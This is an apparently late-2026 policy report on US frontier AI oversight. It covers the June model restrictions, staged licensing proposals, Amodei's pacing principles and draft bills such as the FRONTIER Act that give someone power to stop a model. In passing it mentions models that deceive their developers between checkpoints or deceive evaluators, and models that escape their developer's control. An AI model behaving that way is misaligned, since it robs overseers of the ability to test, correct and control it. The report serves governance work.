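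Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this criticism to the June decisions, and much of it fits. Commerce used its power over exports to remove a product from the American market, and did so through a private letter. It changed its position twice in 18 days, and no judge ruled on any of the decisions. But Lutnick acted under a statute that Congress passed in 2018, so the request to OpenAI is a better example of power exercised without legal form.

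People who usually oppose AI regulation objected too. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, free-market policy experts, warned that unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody could have predicted the order. By the end of June, some AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were asking for a formal framework, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

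### How much two cases can show

The events of June 2026 show that the executive branch can delay a frontier model within hours or days without a new statute, that at least two leading developers will comply, and that a restriction can end before a court can review it. A legislature that wants judicial review of short emergency stops would therefore have to let judges hear a case after the restriction ends or require them to rule within days.

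Without the test results and the standard, outsiders can't tell from these two cases how good the government's judgement was. Both restrictions ended in release. The government may have found a real problem that the developer then fixed, which would justify the delay, or there may never have been much of a problem, which would make the restriction a false alarm.

Publishing the results would help, but two cases are weak evidence of a reviewer's accuracy. Even if both restrictions turned out to be correct, a reviewer who is right only 70% of the time would get both right about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The results would also cover only models the government restricted, so they couldn't show how many dangerous models it failed to restrict.

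### The framework, the accord and the new task force

An official announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had not published it by October 13, when Conner asked which models it covered and who could read it. Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise in which the government keeps its benchmarks classified but publishes a threshold for computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review.

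One publicly known limit of the framework is that it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese developers were never likely to cooperate voluntarily, but American open models are also exempt from review, even though nobody can recall them after release.

On September 29, Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and review by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord requires no government approval and relies much more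 on the companies' own checks than the June restrictions did.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its leaders, who also include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group coordinates federal policy and must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027.

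A presidential announcement can't give the group legal power to approve models, but its members lead agencies that have powers of their own. The group could settle disagreements between departments that the June order left open, but it could also make their decisions less independent, since everyone involved answers to the White House. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

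The task force and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on December 3. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by December 31, and minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These are the first deadlines outsiders can use to check whether the companies have kept their promises, though the accord carries no legal penalty if they haven't.

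Government testing has become harder to follow. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could change or suppress the centre's findings, while others think closer contact with the president could bring it more influence and money.

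## Proposals to approve training and deployment in stages

When the US government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, their developers had already finished training them. Several earlier proposals, mostly from 2023 and 2024, would require developers to get a regulator's approval before training starts and further approvals to continue. The older US licensing process for nuclear reactors similarly requires one approval to build a reactor and another to operate it.

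Most of these proposals give every decision to a single regulator. That regulator can use what it learns at one stage in the next, but if it misjudges a danger before training, it may make the same mistake at release.

### Licences for the data centre, training and release

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how three licences could work. Microsoft, which supplied the computers for ChatGPT, would get a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would then apply for a development licence to train a model at one of those sites, and for a deployment licence once the model was finished.

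Microsoft would have to show that its buildings and hardware were secure. OpenAI would have to control who could reach the model's weights, guard against disloyal staff and test the model at regular intervals during training. To get the deployment licence, OpenAI would have to show that the finished model behaved safely and that it had dealt with any problems found during testing. It would also have to keep monitoring the model after release.

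Smith does not choose a regulator. The Department of Commerce has experience with export controls on chips, and the Department of Energy has supercomputers and staff who understand nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency. Smith thinks the regulator's speed may matter more than anything else.

He doesn't specify whether a problem at one stage would reopen an earlier licence. If the final review reveals that someone copied the weights during training, the regulator should be able to suspend the data centre's licence before another developer trains a model there.

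Smith also mentions a simpler system with just a deployment licence, which a developer could get only if it had trained the model safely. The regulator could review the whole training run afterwards. But if someone had already stolen the weights, refusing the licence would not get them back.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most tasks. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a different set of licences, all from one agency:

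| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Data centres and cloud providers above 10^17 operations per second | Track its hardware and check who its customers are |
| Training | Developers planning a run of more than 10^25 operations | Present a plan for managing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Application | Companies building a product on a licensed model | Declare the product's purposes and sectors |

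The compute threshold is very low. A site at the threshold would need 10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or more than three years at full speed, to complete a run at the training threshold. A site with about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, would need a licence. The low threshold would make it harder to hide a large run by splitting it among small sites, but the agency would also have to license many university clusters that couldn't train a frontier model.

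The application licence is meant to stop a developer from getting approval for one narrow use of a general-purpose model and then selling it for everything. It does not replace a sectoral regulator's approval, so the company selling a diagnostic tool to the hospital would need both. ControlAI does not say which should come first.

Under ControlAI's plan, a board of experts could order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application even if it had a licence. The agency would have commissioners from both parties serving staggered terms, like the Securities and Exchange Commission. ControlAI wants the agency to be independent, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss the commissioners at will.

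### Requirements written during training

*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for certifying new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training run exceeded a large compute threshold. After early consultation, the process would run as follows:

| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will grow and proof of agreed security measures | Authorises the run |
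| During training | A plan of experiments to show that the model meets each requirement | Monitors the run and writes the requirements for release |
| After training | The results of the experiments | Checks them and issues a "deployment card" with the conditions for lawful use |
| After release | Continued safety and security measures | Supervises the model under those conditions |

The first approval therefore allows training but does not promise release. Because the regulator writes the requirements during the model's development, it can respond to unexpected abilities. The combined reactor licence, by contrast, fixes the tests before construction. However, the developer must spend most of its money before it knows what it has to prove under staged approval. The regulator may also come under pressure to write requirements that a nearly finished model can already meet.

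*Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's capabilities at checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. If these estimates differ sharply from those in the original application, the regulator has good reason to reconsider its authorisation.

The proposal cites the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 despite more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the two crashes of the FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. Boeing had made a piece of flight-control software more powerful late in development, and some FAA officials who relied on the earlier description didn't know about the change. An AI law should require a developer to report such changes and should let the regulator reopen any finding they affect.

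### A competition authority with one task

Shahar Avin's flowchart in *AI Regulation*, made for AI:FAR, a research programme at the University of Cambridge, gives an economic regulator a small role. It starts with the model a developer plans to train. If the expected risk is very high, training the model would be a serious crime. If the risk is high, the developer would need permission from a national regulator or a recognised peer-review process.

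The developer then assesses the risks itself, an auditor reviews the assessment, and the regulator receives a report. This step can reveal very high risks that the permission process missed. Next, the developer trains a small version of the model and submits it to outside evaluators. If it behaves safely, the developer trains larger versions, with an outside evaluation at each checkpoint. If the model shows unexpected dangerous behaviour at any of these points, development stops, regardless of the regulator's earlier decision.

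An outside auditor also reviews the plan to specialise the model for particular uses, such as diagnosis. Before release, experts try to make the model do harm, and members of the public give their views on its benefits and risks. The project stops if the benefits do not outweigh the risks, but the flowchart doesn't show who makes that judgement.

The developer then has the model to itself for some years, as a drug company does under a patent. When this period ends, an auditor examines the model again in light of how people have used it and how society has changed. If the model seems safe, the developer or someone else publishes it as open source. If not, a national body or an international consortium takes it over. Further audits follow at regular intervals.

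The competition authority's only joint task with a "central risk body" is to agree how long the exclusive period should last. Neither approves training or release. This keeps economic arguments out of the safety decision while giving the competition authority a way to limit the developer's market power.

The two bodies could easily disagree, because a competition authority would usually prefer a short period and a risk body might want a long one. The flowchart has no rule for breaking a deadlock. A law could set a default length that applies until they agree, so the developer doesn't keep its monopoly just because they disagree.

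### Amodei's outline

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revived the idea of regulating AI before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier.

A developer would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when it starts training the model, when it begins using the model internally, and before release. A government agency or a licensed private body would test the model. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could use a defined procedure to block the model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. The tests would also cover security. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy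 suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions simulated cyberattacks to see how well a company protects its model weights.

Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with nearly the same access as employees. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed account, they could come from the government or from private bodies it licenses, and Amodei compares them to bank supervisors.

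The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. If a new frontier model were significantly more capable than earlier ones, its developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The responsible agency could extend the wait, and work on safety and security would probably be exempt. Anthropic has begun with its own 14-day wait.

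Under the fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety measures for each. It could block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, without having to show that disaster was imminent. Hot Air reports that Amodei suggests CAISSI for this role, though its small budget would make the work difficult.

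Amodei's outline is closer to a power to stop than to staged licensing. A developer must complete the assessments and tests, but after that the government has to act if it wants to block the model. The waiting period applies automatically and ends automatically after 90 days, so the developer may then start using the model to build the next one even if the agency has been too busy to study it.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the waiting-period proposal using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because developers can continue their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in his first essay that slowing down might gain a year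 or two.

The forecast depends on its assumptions about how fast AI can speed up research. It also measures only the delay, whereas the wait is partly meant to let people study each new model before it helps build another. Even a short wait could be useful if the evaluators have access from the first day and the agency extends the wait when they find a problem.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but expects companies to game them. He claims that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another for its own decisions. He notes that the embedded evaluators haven't received all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A law could address this by specifying what evaluators may see and making refusal of access grounds for blocking the model.

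### What a regulator can judge before training

Some harm can happen before anyone outside the company uses a model. In Smith's example, a company trains a frontier model in a data centre with poor security, and a rival country steals the model. A regulator that doesn't review the model until just before release would be too late to prevent the theft.

Internal use can also have large effects. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of the increase to help from AI, WPXI reports. Anthropic had invited METR, which relied on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. If the estimate is right, an unreleased model can speed up the development of its successor.

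The main objection to approval before training is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. *Certified Safe* accepts that new abilities can appear suddenly. It notes that no model trained before 2020 did much better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the best models matched human experts by 2024.

A regulator that refused training runs on the basis of poor predictions would do little good. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that companies plan 100 runs, ten of which would produce a dangerous model. From the plans alone, the regulator refuses three of the dangerous runs and 18 of the 90 safe ones. Seven dangerous runs would still go ahead, and the refusals would be justified only if the harm from a dangerous model were at least six times the benefit of a safe one.

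Without predicting capabilities, the regulator can still check whether the data centre is secure, whether the developer can stop the run, and whether outside evaluators will have access. The first approval should depend mainly on these checks. Anthropic's recent delay suggests that they could find real problems. The company postponed its next training run from November to January and says that in the meantime it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The count is Anthropic's own and doesn't show how many issues were serious.

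Checkpoints can then catch many capabilities that regulators could not predict in the first review. Suppose a run takes 100 days, with a checkpoint every ten days and five days of testing at each. If training pauses during the tests, nine checkpoints add 45 days. If training continues, the tests add no time, but a dangerous ability that appears just after day 50 will not show up in the results until day 65. A regulator could let training continue through the early checkpoints and require it to pause for the later ones, when the model is more likely to be dangerous.

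Avin says his blueprint does not address some dangers, including a model that begins to deceive its developers between checkpoints without any warning.

### What drug approval can teach

Supporters of approval before release often cite the FDA. Congress gave the agency power over new drugs in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. According to *Certified Safe*, the manufacturer had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity.

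The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a drug, and if the FDA did nothing, the company could normally start selling it. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She kept finding the evidence incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The company was still waiting when doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress gave the FDA 180 days, required companies to prove that a drug worked, and stopped letting drugs be sold just because the FDA had not acted. The case is a strong argument against letting companies proceed with frontier models when a regulator misses its deadline.

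Drug-style approval would still fit AI badly in several ways. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examines the problem with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They identify four main difficulties:

- It is hard to define the product that needs approval. A drug is a particular substance, but a developer can combine one model with many different tools and safeguards.
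- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the possible harms. A drug trial can estimate how many patients will have a heart attack, but there is no similar trial for a model that might escape human control.
- The harm may spread to people who never used the product. If a criminal uses a model to write a computer virus, the victims are other people.
- Several companies share the work. One may supply the computers, another may train the model, and a third may turn it into a product.

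Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation. They think governments could learn from lighter forms of regulation and from better tests before deciding how to use approval regulation.

Staged licences address the last difficulty fairly well, because each company can have its own licence. *Certified Safe* also argues that frontier AI suits approval in some respects, because developers build their models in similar steps and the regulator would receive few applications, since few companies can afford to build these models. But it admits that designing reliable tests for every safety requirement remains a major challenge. Adding stages cannot solve that problem if the regulator doesn't know what to measure.

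### Models without a clear release date

A law that requires approval before release must define a release. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google introduced four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18, 2026. A regulator that took 60 days to review each model would still have been working on the first when Google introduced the fourth. Developers can also change a model's behaviour without giving it a new name.

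ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that are substantially similar to one with an existing licence and involve no significant increase in capability. That would save a lot of work, but small changes add up. If each update improves a model's score on some test by 2%, twenty updates improve it by almost 49% (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49), even though each version is very similar to the last. The regulator should therefore compare every update with the last version it fully tested, not the last version it approved.

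An approval could also cover a range of capabilities and safeguards, and the developer could change the model freely within that range. The FDA's advance approval of planned changes to medical software is a precedent. For a frontier model, the developer would need to run the agreed tests after each important change and report the results, and evaluators would check a sample.

### Thresholds that go out of date

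ControlAI's training threshold of 10^25 operations matches the EU's. Hot Air quotes a critic who estimates that training current frontier models takes about 10^27, a hundred times as many. *Certified Safe* reports that training compute had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. If compute grows fourfold a year, a threshold set at the frontier falls to 1% of frontier compute in about 3.3 years. A rule meant for a handful of companies could then cover many ordinary developers.

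The same threshold can also become too high. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take less than 4 × 10^24 in three years. A dangerous model could then fall below ControlAI's threshold while less dangerous models that used more compute stayed above it.

ControlAI would let its expert board revise the thresholds, and Avin would have the national regulator do so regularly after consulting experts. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute. According to Deutscher, OpenAI's leaders suggested something similar on the same day, writing that developers should have to demonstrate enough safeguards before passing each new level of capability.

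Capability is closer than compute to what regulators care about, but they can measure it only once there is a model to test. A compute threshold is therefore useful for deciding who must apply before training. Regulators could then use test results to exempt harmless models from the later stages and to add dangerous ones that fell below the threshold.

### The advantage for large companies

Smith warns that complicated rules could keep a few powerful companies dominant. A fixed cost of $20 million for tests and lawyers would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $100 million run. Large companies would also have more influence over what the regulator considers normal practice.

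Amodei's critics accuse him of wanting this result. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that regulation for companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out, Freedom Bunker reports. Hot Air claims that the outside evaluators would come from a network that Anthropic helped build and fund. Hot Air's argument relies heavily on insinuation, but the potential conflict of interest justifies a rule barring evaluators from taking money from the companies they assess or from those companies' major investors.

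Amodei replies that the regulation he supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". This would spare most start-ups the cost of approval, but not a new company that wanted to compete at the frontier. A regulator could help such a company by charging fees in proportion to the size of the training run and offering a standard set of tests. ControlAI's application licence might be a heavier burden on small companies, because even a ten-person business would need one to sell a product built on a licensed model.

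Avin proposes limiting how long a developer can profit from its position. Competitors would eventually get a safe model for free. But if the exclusive period lasted several years, the model would probably be obsolete by the time it was released, so it would do little to help them catch up.

### Approval or a ban

Other critics think no system of approvals would be safe enough. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulation. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, objects that Amodei's proposals would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

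Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project oppose case-by-case approval. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would continue to take the same risks "but now with a stamp of approval". The difficulty of predicting danger is most serious for models that could deceive their evaluators, and checks on security and shutdown plans would not solve it.

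Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The critics want someone other than the company to make that decision.

A ban and a licensing system can work together. Avin would make it a crime to train the most dangerous models and require permission to train those one level below. The agency ControlAI proposes would forbid superintelligence and AI that improves other AI, while licensing less capable models. Under a ban, the regulator doesn't have to judge each model far above the line, but someone still has to decide whether a borderline model is banned. If Congress defines the line by capability, the regulator can't be sure before training that a model will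 stay below it. If Congress defines it by compute instead, the line will need regular revision.

The choice also depends on other countries. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of 126 days, as in Gould and Bostock's forecast, would use up roughly one-third to two-thirds of that lead, although American export controls could slow Chinese developers too. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an agreement with China. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Alex Amadori, who works at ControlAI, also argues that governments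 must restrict development worldwide, because controlling only deployment would leave the main danger in place.

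## Draft laws and plans that assign the power to stop a model

Most American plans from 2026 are less ambitious than staged licensing. They would let developers train and release a model without permission, but would give someone the power to stop it if it proved dangerous. The plans differ on who should hold that power and whether a judge must approve its use first.

### The plans and where they stand

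The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these proposals. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

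Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms from Reuters in mid-September, when the senators had not yet published a text.

Three AI companies have also offered plans. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on June 2, 2026, and Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on June 10. By October, Anthropic was also showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In July, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded testing body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* examines his plan and a similar one that the White House was reviewing.

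Outside the industry, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has published a blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. In September, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2026) called for a new agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who criticised the informal negotiations over the June restrictions, also favour an expert agency.

None of these plans had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

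| Design | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Role of the courts | If a deadline passes | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers, for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce | Review final orders | The restriction ends | Other federal bodies, on catastrophic-risk grounds; states, in part |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Decide | None reported | Other federal bodies; states, in part |
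| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody, beyond existing law | No special role | The developer may release | States, on the same risks |
| Senate draft | In dispute | The government | Hear challenges | Not settled | States, in part |
| ARI's plan | Government examiners, perhaps later private verifiers | Named senior officials | Must extend the order | The restriction ends | Nobody |
| Hassabis's body | The body itself | Not settled | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
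| Sunstein's commission | Not specified | The commission | Probably review orders | Not specified | Nobody named |

### An emergency order from one official

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act with or without a warning from an independent verification organisation. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one of these organisations, which would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of identifying it.

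The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect immediately and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding.

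Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0 and the developer asks for a hearing on day 5. The Secretary must rule by day 35. The provisional order then ends seven days after the ruling, on day 42 at the latest, unless a final order has replaced it. If the Secretary never rules, the provisional order ends on day 45 and the developer is no longer bound by it. The Secretary can't then issue a final order, which requires the ruling, or a second provisional order on the same facts.

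Silence also favours the developer one step earlier, where it is more worrying. If a verifier reports an imminent catastrophic risk, the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond. If the Secretary does nothing, the model stays on the market and the bill requires no explanation.

The checks on the Secretary within the Commerce Department are weak. The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints and must consult but can overrule. The Secretary can also choose the officer who conducts the hearing. But at the hearing, the Secretary has to show the developer the information behind the order and demonstrate that the evidence is adequate.

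Under this bill, Congress gets a copy of every order within three days. The federal district court in Washington can review final orders, but until an order is final, a developer can sue only on constitutional grounds. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a similar restriction under the bill could again end before a judge considered whether the evidence justified it. Anthropic would at least have received a written account of the problem and the conditions for lifting the order.

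One provision could discourage the Secretary from setting clear standards. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding behind a final order, but only if the department has published methods for judging that kind of risk. The Secretary could therefore avoid the assessment by not publishing any methods.

The order can apply only to particular users, purposes or channels, so the Secretary could close a model's API to foreign customers and leave it open to hospitals. By default, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the order by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

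### Would the exclusive clause have stopped June's export controls?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal body, including the president, to limit a developer's work on a frontier model "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ignore any other restriction imposed on that ground and sue to have it struck down.

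Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic would be a hard case. It clearly restricted the release of two models, but it relied on powers over emerging technology and exports to foreign military intelligence. Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge that fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason. The reported trigger, a way to make the models find and exploit unknown software flaws, would have helped because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with cyber weapons. The words "in substantial part" would also have helped, because the government couldn't avoid the clause just by adding a second reason.

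The government could have replied that the clause did not apply because it expected only smaller attacks or was worried mainly about foreign espionage. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This threshold gives officials an odd incentive to claim a lesser danger, because they can then use any other power that fits. If they think a model could kill thousands, they must follow section 8, with its hearing and time limits.

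The clause would therefore probably have given Anthropic a plausible lawsuit rather than automatic protection. That would still have improved the company's position, because the bill creates a right to sue, while the 2018 export-control statute exempts most decisions from the usual basis for suing an agency. The bill gives the court ten days to set a schedule, but the court would still have struggled to rule within 18 days.

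Lutnick could also have avoided the argument by using section 8 himself. The clause requires the Commerce Department to follow a better procedure but leaves the same official in charge.

It would have helped OpenAI even less, which delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Even if a request counts as an action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model, a right to sue would not have removed any fear OpenAI had of retaliation.

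Sectoral regulators would keep most of their powers. A banking supervisor could still tell a bank to stop using a model that misjudges borrowers, because that problem is unrelated to catastrophic risk. But if the supervisor ordered all banks to drop a model because it might launch a cyberattack, the order would limit the developer's release of the model on the basis of catastrophic risk, which only Commerce may do under the bill. The supervisor would have to persuade the Secretary to act, and section 8 gives other agencies no right to an answer.

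The exclusivity clause in Anthropic's draft bill, as CNA describes it, seems broader. The June letter came from Commerce, so barring other departments from acting would not have stopped it. The draft would have prevented another such letter only if it also required Commerce to go through the court and barred it from using its export powers.

### How dangerous a model has to be

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act has a somewhat longer list of causes, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as acts by an unsupervised model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft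 if a person committed them.

High thresholds make it harder for a government to stop a model for political reasons, such as answers that embarrass the president. But a model that helped criminals carry out 20 separate attacks, each costing $100 million, would cause $2 billion in damage without any single attack reaching the threshold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

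The draft also looks narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June. That framework would let the government block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and the summary does not mention imminence. A company spokesperson said the October draft represented the June proposals. Six weeks later, Amodei's outline for pacing the frontier again included no requirement to show that disaster was imminent.

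The word "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act may also require less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. This reading would give the Secretary wider power to stop models, and it would widen the exclusive clause, shutting other agencies out of more cases. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", so Congress should make clear which meaning it intends.

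Neither bill lets anyone stop a model because of its effect on the economy. If forty banks use the same model and it leads them all to cut off credit to the same borrowers, the result is serious but doesn't fit the bills' definitions. The same is true of job losses.

The Great American AI Act would give economic authorities some duties. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Department of Labor would publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. The government would learn more about the effects of AI, but the department would not gain a say over any model.

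The FRONTIER Act covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Under Secretary may raise this threshold but not lower it, even if more efficient methods produce dangerous models below it. ARI starts from the same figure but would let the regulator adjust it as it becomes less accurate and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

### A judge before or after the stop

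Anthropic's draft requires Commerce to persuade a judge before it can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and delays ordinary court review until the final order. The Senate draft would let a company challenge a decision in federal court, but the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

ARI proposes a middle course in which a senior official named in the statute could order an immediate stop. The order would end after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would remain in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if it found substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

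Suppose officials use all the time each plan allows them, the developer sues as soon as it can, and a judge takes ten days to reach the right ruling.

| Plan | A harmless model is off the market for | A dangerous model stays in use for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | 0 days | 10 days |
| ARI's plan | 13 days | 0 days |
| FRONTIER Act | 55 days | 0 days |

The 55 days are the 45 days of the provisional order plus ten days of court review after the final order. A judge could shorten the wait under Anthropic's draft with a temporary restraining order, if the final law allowed it.

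Which mistake matters more depends on how often officials are right. Let p be the probability that a warning is correct, D the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model in use, and B the daily benefit of a harmless one. Each day of waiting for a judge costs p × D on average, while each day of stopping the model first costs (1 − p) × B. Stopping first is better when

D / B > (1 − p) / p.

If officials are right half the time, stopping a model first is justified when a day's harm exceeds a day's benefit. If they are right one time in ten, the harm must be more than nine times the benefit, and if they are right one time in a hundred, more than 99 times. Stopping first would probably be justified for a model that could help shut down a power grid, even if most warnings were false.

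The case for an immediate stop is even stronger when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because a judge's ruling would come too late if the developer published them first.

But p depends partly on the law. Officials who must defend a stop in court within days are likely to check their evidence more carefully than officials who have 45 days. ARI's plan creates that pressure and still allows a fast stop. A court is also independent of the president in a way that a second federal agency hasn't been since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president can't dismiss a federal judge.

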